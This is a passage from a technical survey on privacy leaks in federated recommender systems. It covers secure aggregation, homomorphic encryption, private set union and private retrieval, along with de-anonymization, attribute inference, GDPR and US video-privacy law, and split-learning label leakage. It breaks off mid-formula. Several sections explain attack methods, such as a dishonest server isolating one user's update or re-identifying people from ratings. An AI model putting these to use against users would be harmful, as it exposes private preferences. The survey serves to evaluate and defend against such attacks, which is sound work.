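| Disguised description | Titles | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Disguised description | Its own descriptions | 0.33 | 0.36 |

A language model disguised the item descriptions by rewriting them without names or other direct identifiers. This made the items much harder to identify, but the attack still did far better than guessing. On the film data, the disguise also made predicted ratings less accurate and item rankings worse.

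Beková and Alves also tested whether an attacker who knew a few of a person's ratings could find that person in a set of rating histories by comparing item embeddings. A small number of ratings was often enough. Disguising the descriptions made little difference unless the attacker had only titles.

Beková and Alves didn't study federated recommenders, where the server usually knows the catalogue already. Their result matters most when a device sends embeddings only for the items in its user's history. Their result doesn't directly break *FedCRF*, which passes the text embeddings through its own encoder first. Beková and Alves could identify which of several known text models produced a set of embeddings, but they don't claim that this works on transformed embeddings.

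### Choosing a protection and retesting it

Someone choosing between these protections could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what to hide and from whom. Hiding the list of items requires decoys or noise on every row, whereas hiding only which of them the user liked may take less. A shop that wants to hide its best seller needs protection for its whole dataset.
2. Attack the unprotected system first. Include random guessing, a popularity chart and a simple comparison of which way the rows moved, as well as shadow models and gradient matching. If an attack can't find anything in unprotected updates, its failure against protected ones means little.
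3. Add the protection and tell the attacker how it works. The attacker should know the noise level, the rule for picking decoys and the strength of any penalty, and should use them in its simulations.
4. Give the attacker all of a user's updates over the whole training period. Let it average the noise and compare the lists of items.
5. If the protection is noise, state the maximum length of an update, $\delta$, the epsilon per round and the total epsilon. Decide in advance what a device does when it reaches the total.
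6. Measure accuracy and leakage on the same trained model at several strengths. Report AUC along with F1, and give separate results for people with short histories and for the most exposed users.
7. Compare the protected system with one that sends nothing, in which each device only adjusts its user embedding to a fixed set of item embeddings. If the protected system isn't clearly better, there is little reason to send updates at all.
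8. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the optimiser, the number of local passes or the ratio of negatives, and whenever someone publishes a stronger attack.

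## Hiding individual updates from the server

Unlike decoys and noise, cryptography can protect updates without making the recommendations worse. The server needs only the sum of the updates to build the shared model, so devices can hide their individual updates as long as the server still gets the exact sum. This requires more traffic and computing, and users have to trust other participants or a second server.

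### Masks that cancel in the sum

In secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, or mask. One device adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose Ann's, Ben's and Cara's devices are training the model, and each computes a change to the same number in film A's embedding. Ann's change is +4 small units, Ben's is −3, and Cara's is 0 because she hasn't rated the film. The devices work modulo 100, so 126 becomes 26 and −3 becomes 97.

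| User | Real change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | + 37 (with Ben) + 85 (with Cara) | 26 |
| Ben | −3 | − 37 (with Ann) + 52 (with Cara) | 12 |
| Cara | 0 | − 85 (with Ann) − 52 (with Ben) | 63 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **0** | **101, which becomes 1** |

The server gets the correct total but learns nothing from Ann's 26, because every possible change is equally likely to produce it. Cara's 63 looks just as random, so the server can't tell that she hasn't rated the film. This works only if every device sends a number for every item.

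Each pair of devices agrees on a short secret key, using messages that the server passes on, and expands the key into as many random numbers as it needs. The devices therefore don't need to exchange long lists of masks.

If Cara's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 26 + 12 = 38, which includes 37 left over from the masks she shared with the others. In Google's protocol, as Niu and colleagues describe it, each device splits its key into pieces and distributes them in advance, so that the remaining devices can rebuild Cara's masks if there are enough of them. But a server could then pretend that Cara had dropped out, obtain her masks and use them to read her update. Each device therefore adds a second mask of its own. The other devices help remove either a user's shared masks or her own mask, but never both.

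The extra traffic is moderate for large updates. Niu and colleagues cite 1.98 times the unprotected traffic when 16,384 participants each send about 17 million numbers.

Yang and colleagues try to reduce some of this overhead by letting certain users skip the shared masks. Each device first trains a private model on its own user's ratings, then uses only that model's prediction errors in the federated training. If the private model predicts 4.2 stars for a film the user gave five, the device trains on the remaining 0.8. Devices with accurate private models send their updates unmasked. However, the server can still recover the 0.8 from these updates with the algebra for matrix factorisation, and the largest errors show where the user's taste is least predictable. The server also sees which films the user rated.

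### Encrypting the updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. After proving that gradients reveal ratings, Chai and colleagues protected the gradients with Paillier encryption. Multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers, much as multiplying 2³ by 2⁴ gives 2⁷. Each encryption includes a random number, so two encryptions of zero look different.

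In one system, a single user's device creates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting. All the users get both keys, while the server gets only the public one. In each round, devices download the encrypted item embeddings, decrypt them, train, and upload encrypted gradients. The server combines the gradients without being able to read them. The sum also stays hidden from the server, unlike in ordinary secure aggregation.

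Chai and colleagues timed one round with 610 MovieLens users and embeddings of 100 numbers:

| Films in the catalogue | Gradients for rated films only | Gradients for all films |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 seconds | 91 seconds |
| 320 | 141 seconds | 726 seconds |
| 2,560 | 335 seconds | 5,786 seconds |

With 2,560 films, hiding which ones each user rated increased the time per round from under six minutes to 96. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of films, so a round with the dataset's full 9,724 films would take about six hours. The server's calculations take up about 95% of the time, and a faster machine could shorten them.

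The upload is also large, at about 80 megabytes for 2,560 films. That takes around a second on the experiment's one-gigabit connection but over a minute on a phone uploading at 10 megabits per second. The experiment's 1,024-bit key is short by current standards, and a longer one would slow everything down.

Masks are much faster than Paillier encryption. Wan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Matrix Factorization*, report 297 seconds for a round with 610 users and all 2,560 films, about a twentieth of the time with Paillier. They took the Paillier time from the earlier paper instead of running both systems on one machine, but their laptop had a slower processor than the machine in that paper, so the hardware doesn't explain the advantage. The 297-second figure excludes some calculations that they moved to a preparation stage.

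Their system also lets users check the server's sum. Before sending a masked update, each device commits to a short code computed from its contribution. The codes combine in the same way as the contributions, so everyone can check the new item embeddings against the combined code. After the first round, this should catch a server that sends zeros in place of the real item embeddings, which is the trick London analysed.

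The checks use far more data than the updates. With 300 users and 640 films, the server sends each user about 1.5 megabytes of item embeddings and 35 megabytes of codes and related data.

Besides being faster, masks protect better against an operator who registers fake users. In the Paillier system, all users share one secret key, so an operator with a single fake user can decrypt everyone's updates. Sun and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee that no participant will leak the key, and Chai and colleagues leave this kind of collusion to future work. With masks, a fake user gives the operator only the masks it shares with others, and the server can't read a user's update unless every other participant is fake.

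### Hiding which rows a device changed

To hide which items a user has used, both methods require her device to send every row of the item table, even though she has used very few of the items. This is impractical for a catalogue as large as Taobao's.

In later work, Chai and colleagues sought a compromise between sending only rated items and sending the whole catalogue. The server groups users with similar item lists and calculates how to swap lists between groups so that a list reveals as little as possible about an attribute such as gender. Each device then uploads encrypted zeros for items on its new list that its user never rated, and leaves out rated items that aren't on the list. This reduced the accuracy of attacks on personal attributes by up to 16.7% compared with sending only rated items, while the error in predicted ratings rose by 2.4%. Devices sent 40% to 50% fewer rows than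 if they had sent the whole catalogue. However, the method is designed to hide the attribute rather than the rated items, and the new list may still include some items the user rated.

*Submodel* protocols let a phone download and update only part of the table. The system that Niu and colleagues built for Taobao begins with a *private set union*, which finds all the goods that at least one phone in the round needs without revealing which phone needs which ones.

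Each phone marks its goods in a compact list of zeros and ones (a Bloom filter). Adding up these lists with secure aggregation would reveal how many phones had each product, so every phone replaces its ones with random numbers. If three phones enter 41, 0 and 73 for a product, the total modulo 100 is 14. Any total other than zero means that at least one phone has the product, but the size of the total reveals nothing more. (Random numbers could add up to zero by chance, but with a large modulus this almost never happens.)

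Once the phones have the union, each requests most of the rows it needs and some that it doesn't. For the rows it doesn't need, it uploads masked zeros. Suppose only one of 100 phones has a certain product, and phones request a needed row with probability 0.9 and an unneeded one with probability 0.05. The server sees that phone's update to the row on its own only if the phone requests the row and the other 99 don't:

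$$0.9 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.006$$

Without the unneeded requests, the probability would be 0.9. The requests still reveal some information, because a phone that requests the row has a 15% chance of having the product, up from 1%.

If each phone generated new random answers every round, the server could work out the real items, as it can with new decoys. Each phone therefore stores its first random answer for each product and randomises that answer again in later rounds. Even after unlimited rounds, the server can learn only the stored answer, which may be false. Niu and colleagues do not establish how much the server learns after a given number of rounds.

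The safest setting is for every phone to request the whole union. In the Taobao example, the union for 100 phones with 100 goods each has at most 10,000 rows. At 18 numbers per row, that is about 0.7 megabytes before the overhead of secure aggregation, compared with 134 gigabytes for the full table. There seems to be little reason to accept a weaker setting in a case like this.

On a smaller scale, with 100 phones per round, Niu and colleagues found that this setting cut communication by 80% compared with secure aggregation of a whole model. Finding the union took less than one megabyte per phone and under 40 seconds of computing, even when a fifth of the phones dropped out.

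*Private Federated Submodel Learning via Private Set Union* (2023) uses two databases instead of one server. Both send every phone the rows for all items in the union, which contains each item that at least one phone in the round has. The databases learn only the union and the summed updates, but the union reveals that nobody in the round had any other item.

### Retrieving rows privately

With two servers that don't share information, the basic idea of private information retrieval is fairly simple. Suppose a catalogue has three films with one number each, 10, 5 and 20, and the phone wants the second. It needs to multiply the table by (0, 1, 0), but sending that list would reveal its choice. It splits the list into two random-looking ones that add up to (0, 1, 0) modulo 100:

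| | List received | Answer, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First server | (63, 20, 8) | 90 |
| Second server | (37, 81, 92) | 15 |
| **Sum** | **(0, 1, 0)** | **5** |

Each server multiplies its list by the table and returns the total. The phone adds the two totals and gets 5, the number it wanted. Neither server can tell which film the phone chose.

These lists are as long as the catalogue, so sending them would take at least as much data as sending a column of the table. *SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses *function secret sharing*, which compresses each list into a short key that grows only slowly with the catalogue. The phone can reuse most of the key to upload its change to the same row. Each server expands all users' keys and adds up the results, and the two servers combine their totals to get the real sum. To hide how many items a user has, every phone sends the same number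 of keys, adding dummies or leaving out items as needed.

The table shows one user's upload in one round of matrix factorisation.

| Dataset | Items | Whole table | Selected rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 1,682 | 0.86 MB | 0.17 MB |
| MovieLens 10M | 10,681 | 5.47 MB | 0.28 MB |
| MovieLens 25M | 62,423 | 31.96 MB | 0.51 MB |
| Yelp | 93,386 | 47.81 MB | 0.52 MB |

On Yelp, the upload was 91 times smaller than sending the whole table. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the whole-table figure counts two full copies of random-looking data, one for each server. A phone could replace one copy with a short key that the server expands, which would halve the whole-table upload and reduce the ratio to about 46.

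The saving also depends on the model. With a deep network on MovieLens 100K, the upload fell only from 14.95 to 14.22 megabytes, because most of the model wasn't item embeddings. Sampled negatives also reduce the saving, since a device that adds four negatives for each click needs five times as many rows. Downloads get smaller only if a device requests less than half the catalogue.

Mai and colleagues report that phones needed less than a millisecond to prepare their Yelp uploads. This largely answers, at least for phones, the objection by Pham and colleagues that private retrieval is too demanding. The servers still have to go through the whole catalogue for every row a phone requests. For 100 phones with 100 items each, that means about 930 million steps per server on Yelp and 20 trillion on a catalogue of Taobao's size.

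The two servers must also belong to organisations that won't cooperate against users, because servers that pool their keys can read every request and update. Chai and colleagues think two such organisations are hard to find in practice.

### What the sum still reveals

A sum hides an individual's update only if other people contribute to the same row, and in the Taobao data most rows had a single contributor. For those rows, secure aggregation hides who sent the update but still reveals its contents, even if every phone sends masked zeros for the rows it did not update.

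In plain matrix factorisation, the server could group these rows by direction, as another participant might, and try to work out each user's ratings. It wouldn't immediately know whose ratings they were, but it might find out from a record of which items it had shown to each user. Nobody seems to have tested this attack.

The server can also estimate one person's update by comparing totals from different rounds. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara's changes to a number in the model add up to 9 in one round, and Ann and Ben's add up to 5 in the next. If Ann's and Ben's changes stay about the same, as they may late in training, Cara's was about 4. Large groups drawn at random from millions of phones seldom overlap enough for this. In a small federation, keeping the same groups together would reduce the risk.

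Collusion reduces the size of the group. If Ben and Cara give their masks to the server, it can calculate Ann's change as 26 − 37 − 85 = −96, which is 4 modulo 100. The protection therefore depends on the number of honest participants in the round, not the total number. If one shop in a federation of three colludes, the server can work out the combined total of the other two, but not each shop's share. Even without collusion, the sum may reveal what the group sells most.

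### Isolating one user in the sum

A dishonest server can also remove every other user's contribution from the sum. Pham and colleagues tested this by altering the items that users receive. The server sends the targeted user items with random features and sends everyone else items whose features are all zero. The other users' updates are then zero, so the sum equals the targeted user's update, and RAIFLE can analyse it as if there were no secure aggregation.

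The test simulated search ranking on MQ2007, the dataset with 46 features per result, and each user clicked on results for four queries. The researchers also tried having every participant add random noise before the secure sum. These are the AUCs for a linear ranking model:

| Epsilon for each participant | 10 participants | 100 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
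| 700 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Without noise, the attack recovered the target's clicks perfectly, no matter how many people took part. With noise at an epsilon of 300 and 1,000 participants, it did little better than guessing.

An epsilon of 300 would guarantee almost nothing for an update on its own. But the other participants add noise even when their updates are zero, and the total noise grows with the square root of the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, the total is about 32 times as large as one person's noise. This protects the target about as well as an epsilon between 3 and 4 would protect an update on its own, by the standard calculation for Gaussian noise. The noise harms the shared model less than it would if each device added that much itself, because averaging the updates divides the total noise by 1,000.

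The protection disappears if the other 999 participants are fakes that add no noise, because only the target's own noise is left and her epsilon is 300 again. Her phone can't easily check whether the others are real.

The experiment doesn't carry over directly to a recommender with item embeddings. In matrix factorisation, sending the other users zeros wouldn't make their updates zero, because London's proof shows that the embeddings of their items would still change. An operator might instead give the target her own copies of some films under new identifiers. Only she would have clicked on those copies, so their rows of the sum would come from her alone unless other devices sampled them as negatives. Pham and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

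### Comparing the options

| Option | Who must be trusted | What is hidden from the server | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks on the whole table | Enough other participants in each round | Individual updates and item lists | Up to about twice the unprotected traffic for large updates | Rows with one contributor, overlapping groups, isolated users |
| Shared-key encryption of the whole table (Chai and colleagues) | Every user who holds the secret key | Updates, item lists and the sum | 96 minutes per round for 610 users and 2,560 films | One leaked key exposes everyone |
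| Set union with masks (Niu and colleagues) | Enough other participants in each round | Individual updates, and who needs which items if everyone requests the whole union | Under 1 MB per phone to find the union, plus the rows | The same as for masks, and the union itself is visible |
| Private retrieval and upload (Mai and colleagues) | At least one of two servers | Individual updates and item lists | 0.52 MB upload for 93,386 items, and heavy work for the servers | Servers that collude, and rows with one contributor |
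| Masks with noise from every participant | Many real participants who add their noise | Individual updates, item lists and most of one person's effect on the sum | Some loss of accuracy | Fake participants that add no noise |

For a catalogue of a few thousand items, masking the whole table is the simplest choice, since the upload is only a megabyte or two. With tens of thousands of items or more, a set union or private retrieval becomes worthwhile, depending on whether the operator can find an independent organisation to run a second server. In either case, noise is worth adding if many rows have only one contributor, because masks alone would leave those rows readable.

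## What leaked preferences mean for users

If an operator works out someone's preferences from her updates, most of what it learns will be trivial, such as that she liked a popular thriller. But a long enough list of preferences can identify her even if it doesn't include her name, and it can suggest facts about her that she never gave the service.

### Putting a name to an anonymous list

A server normally knows which account sent an update, so its operator often already has the user's name. Re-identification matters when a system separates updates from names, as Brave's proposed design does by shuffling reports. It also matters when only one device changed a given row in a secure sum.

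The best-known demonstration used Netflix ratings rather than a federated system. In October 2006, Netflix announced a contest to improve its recommendations and released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. It told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't find themselves reliably in the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger could find a subscriber in the data with far less information.

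One de-anonymization algorithm compares the few ratings an attacker knows with every record in the dataset. It gives obscure films more weight because few other people have rated them. It declares a match only if the best-matching record scores well above the second best.

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates accurate to three days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
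| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two of them possibly wrong, without dates | 84% |

80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 500, so having to know such films is not much of a restriction.

A large crowd of users offers surprisingly little protection. Suppose every other record agrees with hers on less than a fraction $q$ of her items, and the attacker knows $m$ of her items, chosen at random. Any one wrong record fits all of them with probability at most $q^m$, so among $N$ records the chance of a false match is at most

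$$N q^m$$

If $q$ is one half, 26 known items bring this below 1% for a dataset the size of Netflix's. For a service with 100 times as many users, 33 would be enough. Real attackers need far fewer, because two people's histories seldom overlap that much. Most Netflix subscribers had nobody in the data with a similarity score above 0.5, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only which films people had rated, ignoring the stars and dates. A list of clicks can therefore identify someone even without ratings or dates.

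"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" also tested its method on the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb, and found two of them in the Netflix data. The best-matching record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly everyone else the lead was no more than two. The sample was too small to show how many IMDb users were exposed.

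The researchers used one of the two records to guess at the person's politics, religion and attitude to gay themes, none of which the public ratings revealed. They had no way to check these guesses, and some were flimsy. For instance, they wondered whether a low rating for *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, implied something about the viewer's weight. Even a wrong guess can do harm if somebody acts on it.

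A list recovered from updates would contain mistakes, but the method tolerates some. Suppose a colleague knows eight films a user has watched. If an attack recovers the user's history almost perfectly, as RAIFLE did for most MovieLens users, nearly all eight will be on the list. If it finds only 59% of the user's films, roughly the share the shadow-model attack found, about five of the eight will be on the list. The Netflix tests assumed at least six correct matches out of eight, so the user would be harder to identify, though not necessarily safe.

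Updates can also reveal roughly when a user watched a film. If the film first appears among her real choices in this week's round, she probably watched it since the last round.

### Guessing gender, age and occupation

In an *attribute inference* attack, the attacker predicts users' personal details instead of items. The attacker starts with some users whose details are already known, learns how their updates or embeddings differ with those details, and applies the pattern to everyone else.

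In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, the attacker knew the gender and age group of 10% of users and received every user's updates to a graph-based model. On MovieLens 100K, the attack achieved an F1 score of 0.677 for inferring gender and 0.528 for inferring which of three age groups a user belonged to. Results on a larger MovieLens dataset were almost the same. The attack clearly outperformed random guessing.

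There are two reasons to discount these figures. First, the recommender used each person's age, gender and occupation as inputs, and the devices uploaded the part of the model that processed them. That part leaked the most, so the attacker may have been recovering what users had typed in rather than inferring it from their taste in films. Second, random guessing is a weak baseline for gender, as it was in Chai and colleagues' test on the same users. The paper doesn't state how it averages F1 over the two genders, but if it uses the version that equals accuracy, always guessing "male" would have scored about 0.71.

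The same researchers tested a defence that adds more noise to the parts of the model that leak more. These are the results for two other recommenders on MovieLens 100K:

| Model | Noise | Hit rate, top 20 | F1 for age | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | None | 0.080 | 0.594 | 0.696 |
| Graph | Adaptive | 0.076 | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Neural | None | 0.075 | 0.509 | 0.651 |
| Neural | Adaptive | 0.073 | 0.474 | 0.620 |

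The noise reduced accuracy only slightly, but it gave little protection with the neural model. Its formal privacy guarantee is very weak, because the epsilon of 30 to 60 applies separately to each number in the update, and the update contains thousands of numbers.

Hu and Song (2024) provide better evidence on gender in *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack*. They report AUC, which an attacker can't raise by always guessing the majority gender. But their attacker reads the trained user embeddings, not the updates, so the results apply to a server that receives those embeddings, as in the later version of FedGNN, or has reconstructed them.

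The defence lets each user choose which attributes to hide. For example, users who are willing to reveal their gender help train a classifier that predicts gender from a user embedding. The devices of users who want to hide their gender then adjust those users' embeddings until the classifier can't predict their gender. The table shows results on the larger MovieLens dataset, with AUC for gender and F1 for the other attributes.

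| Attribute | Random guessing | Graph model | Graph model, defended | Neural model | Neural model, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.817 | 0.631 | 0.755 | 0.602 |
| Age | 0.14 | 0.489 | 0.283 | 0.358 | 0.212 |
| Occupation | 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.117 |

The attacker could clearly infer gender from the embeddings. The age results are weaker evidence of a leak, because about 35% of the people in this dataset are between 25 and 34, so always guessing that group would score about 0.35. The neural model's 0.358 is barely above that, but the graph model's 0.489 does show a leak. Occupation doesn't seem to leak much. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the attacker inferred users' locations with an F1 of about 0.26, but Hu and Song give no baseline for this.

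With the graph model, the defence reduced the hit rate on MovieLens from 0.843 to 0.783. The hit rate also depends on how much other users disclose. When users kept 30% of their attributes private, the system could cut the AUC for gender to 0.56 with a hit rate of 0.75, but the same protection lowered the hit rate to 0.63 when everyone kept all their attributes private. The test attacker was the same kind of small neural network as the classifier that the defence trains against, so a different attacker might recover more.

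None of this hides which films a person watched, so anyone who has that list can still make guesses from it, as Chai and colleagues did.

### What the service knows anyway

A streaming service knows which films a user watches because it sends them to her. In the five-film example, it would know without the update that she watched A and D, but it would learn from the update that she loved A and hated D. A service that doesn't deliver the items itself might learn nearly everything it knows about her choices and opinions from the same attack.

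| Service | What it normally knows without reading updates | What updates could add |
|---|---|---|
| Film streaming | Which films it sent, and when | Private ratings, and films she watched elsewhere |
| Online shop | What she bought, and her address | Items she looked at but didn't buy, if the app trains on them |
| News app that downloads a batch of articles | Which articles it sent | Which ones she read |
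| Search engine | Her query and the results | Which results she clicked |
| Guide to local places | Which suggestions it sent | Where she went |

If the operator's logs already contain a user's viewing history, keeping that history out of the model updates does not protect it from anyone at the company. This is a strong objection to treating every successful attack as a disaster.

Pham and colleagues reply that a provider often doesn't need users' interactions to do its job. A search engine can deliver results without learning which link the user clicks. They add that a company holding this data may leak it by accident or on purpose. The reply is convincing for search and for news apps that send articles in batches, but much less so for streaming or shopping, where the company must know what it delivered.

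Even when a service already has users' viewing logs, model updates can reveal the same preferences to others. A streaming service might delete its logs after 90 days while a contractor that runs the training server keeps the updates for years. In systems where participants exchange models, the recipients are strangers who never had the logs.

Running an attack with and without the model updates is one way to measure what they add. Suppose a service guesses which of 20 films a user liked by assuming she liked the ones she finished, and gets 14 right. If it gets 19 right when it also uses her updates, they add five correct answers. Random guessing would get about 10 right, so using that as the baseline would overstate the updates' contribution as about nine.

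### Are updates personal data in Europe?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An update from a known account appears to meet this definition easily, because the operator can calculate ratings from it. If so, the operator would need consent, or another legal ground, to collect the updates, and the hope in the 2019 Huawei paper that on-device training would make consent unnecessary was too optimistic.

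In *Federated Learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcome federated learning because it reduces how much data people have to share. But they warn against assuming that either the exchanged data or the finished model is anonymous, and ask for a technical and legal analysis of each system.

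*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers an AI model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on or obtain such data by querying it. The assessment must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

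The opinion covers models rather than updates, but a device that uploads its changed item embeddings is uploading part of a model trained on one person's data. RAIFLE needs about a minute per user on an ordinary computer, so it would be hard to argue that such an attack is unlikely to be used. An average over thousands of devices is more likely to meet the opinion's standard, provided no item's row comes from only one device.

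A company may rely on its "legitimate interest" instead of consent, but it must show that it couldn't reach its goal in a less intrusive way. Since secure aggregation exists, an operator that collects individual updates unmasked would have to justify this, at least when the catalogue is small enough to mask with little overhead. Users' reasonable expectations also count, and a person who reads that her data never leaves her phone doesn't expect the company to work out her ratings.

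The GDPR puts stricter limits on *special category* data, which includes health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the EDPB's opinion doesn't cover special category data or profiling. The main authority on inferred data is the EU Court of Justice. Its August 2022 ruling in case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials to declare their interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, and that such data get the same protection as data that state it directly.

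A partner's name is much stronger evidence than a film rating, and the court didn't consider recommenders. But in October 2024, in case C-21/23, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else, so the inference doesn't have to be certain. A shop whose updates reveal medicine purchases should probably treat those updates as health data. The question is more open for a film service, and the answer may depend on whether anyone uses the ratings to draw such inferences.

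(The European Commission proposed changes to the definition of personal data in November 2025, so an assessor should check which text is in force.)

The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) recommends assessing whether an attacker could observe gradients, watch the model change over time, see a single participant's update or manipulate the model. There are attacks on recommenders that use each of these four capabilities.

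### Viewing records in US law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but it has had a law protecting the privacy of video rentals since 1988. *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026) traces the law to a video store clerk who gave a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The reporter published an article about them on the eve of Bork's Senate hearings.

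The Video Privacy Protection Act forbids video providers from knowingly disclosing information that identifies a customer as having requested or obtained specific videos. Damages are $2,500 per violation, according to Today's General Counsel's *Supreme Court to Hear Case Involving Video Privacy Protection Act* (2026). One violation for each of a million users would bring damages to $2.5 billion.

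The act restricts disclosure to others, so a streaming service that analyses updates on its own server probably isn't disclosing anything. It could be if another company runs the server, or if the service's app sends models directly to other users.

Whether the act applies would also depend on whether an update "identifies" what someone watched. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York held that information counts only if an ordinary person could use it to identify someone's viewing. Hardly any ordinary person could run a gradient-matching attack, so updates would probably fall outside the act there. The appeals court in Boston used a broader test in *Yershov v. Gannett* (2016), asking whether a disclosure was reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal which videos a person had obtained. Because several attacks have been published, a company would find it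 harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen updates revealing this information.

The U.S. Supreme Court is now considering a different part of the act, its definition of "consumer," in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026). A man who subscribed to a sports site's newsletter accuses Paramount of disclosing his viewing history to Facebook, and the court must decide whether the newsletter makes him a "consumer" of a video provider. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* (2026) reports that two appeals courts protect only people who subscribe to video or audio material itself, while other courts have read the word more broadly.

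The Supreme Court heard the case on 14 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* describes several justices as hesitant to extend the act, whereas Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, saw the court leaning toward doing so. The ruling could matter a great deal to a news or shopping app that also shows videos and has a federated recommender, but it will matter little to a service whose users pay for films, because they are consumers under either reading of the act.

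### What to record and what to tell users

European authorities decide claims of anonymity case by case and start with the company's own documents. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to write down how likely it is that someone could extract personal data. For a federated recommender, that record might look like this, with invented entries for a film service:

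| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What does the operator know without updates? | Films streamed in the last 90 days |
| What could updates add? | Star ratings, and older viewing |
| Who can read one person's update? | Nobody, if enough honest phones take part in the round |
| How well do attacks work on the most exposed users? | Separate scores for people with fewer than ten films |
| Which items are sensitive? | 340 titles about health, religion or sexuality, tested separately |
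| Could the list identify someone without a name? | Yes, so the company treats it as personal data |
| How long does anyone keep updates? | Only until the server has added them up |
| What is the legal ground? | Consent, with a separate question for sensitive titles |

"Your data never leaves your phone" would be a misleading notice for users. A company that masks the updates could write, for example: "Your phone keeps your ratings and sends us changes to our model. Those changes could reveal what you like, so your phone scrambles them, and we can read only the total from a large group. We still know which films we stream to you. You can turn this off and keep getting recommendations." To be honest with users, a company that doesn't mask the updates would have to tell them that it could work out their ratings if it tried.

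## What leaked preferences mean for competing firms

A shop that joins a federation may be sending its updates to a rival, or to a coordinator that could become one. Many shops still have a reason to join, because they have too little data to build a good recommender alone. Mi and colleagues observe that companies treat their data as assets they can't share, so shops are unlikely to pool their records instead.

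Other companies join because they know different things about the same people. A video platform knows what its users watch, while an advertiser knows which of them bought its shoes. Together, they could predict purchases better than either could alone.

| What a rival might learn | How it could use this | Evidence that training reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling category | Launch a competing range | Tests on image classifiers, not recommenders |
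| Weak lines | Avoid stocking them, or buy up the shop's surplus | Very little |
| Customer segments | Aim advertising at the shop's best customers | Tests on individual users, not on a shop's update |
| Who buys after seeing an advertisement, and how often | Change advertising prices, or help another advertiser | Tests on real advertising records |

### Three shops and a coordinator that also sells

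Suppose three shops train a recommender together on a marketplace. The marketplace's owner coordinates the training and also sells goods of its own. These figures are invented:

| Shop | Sales in the training data | Food | Clothing | Cosmetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 1,000 | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| C | 5,000 | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The owner doesn't sell cosmetics yet, but it infers from B's updates that cosmetics are B's top category. It could launch its own range and keep prices low until B gives up, paying for this with profits from food. It could also approach B's suppliers, or raise its fees for cosmetics sellers, knowing that B depends on cosmetics.

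Knowing only the top category could mislead the owner, though. B sells 550 cosmetics and A sells 2,000, so A is the bigger competitor even though cosmetics are its weakest line. The training counts that shops report for federated averaging would help, because they are a rough guide to how much each shop sells.

The value of the inference depends on how well the owner could have guessed without it. Zhou and colleagues identified the top category 78% of the time in their shopping test. Suppose a launch in B's top category earns €100,000 and a launch in any other category loses €40,000. If the owner can pick the right category half the time from public information, it can expect to earn €30,000 per launch, and the attack raises this to about €69,000. If the owner can already pick correctly 75% of the time, the attack adds only about €4,000 per launch.

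### How a platform can tell which users bought

The best evidence of leaks between companies comes from advertising. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies a platform that shows a company's advertisements and tries to predict who will buy. Most of the researchers worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

In *split learning*, the two companies each hold half of a neural network:

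1. They match their records, so that both know which person each training example refers to.
2. The platform runs its half on what it knows about a person and sends the resulting numbers to the advertiser.
3. The advertiser runs the other half, which predicts whether the person will buy, and compares the prediction with what happened.
4. The advertiser sends back a gradient, which shows how the platform's numbers should change to reduce the error.

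The advertiser never sends the purchase record, or *label*. But the gradient for each person is

$$\mathbf{g} = (\hat{p} - y)\,\nabla h(\mathbf{z})$$

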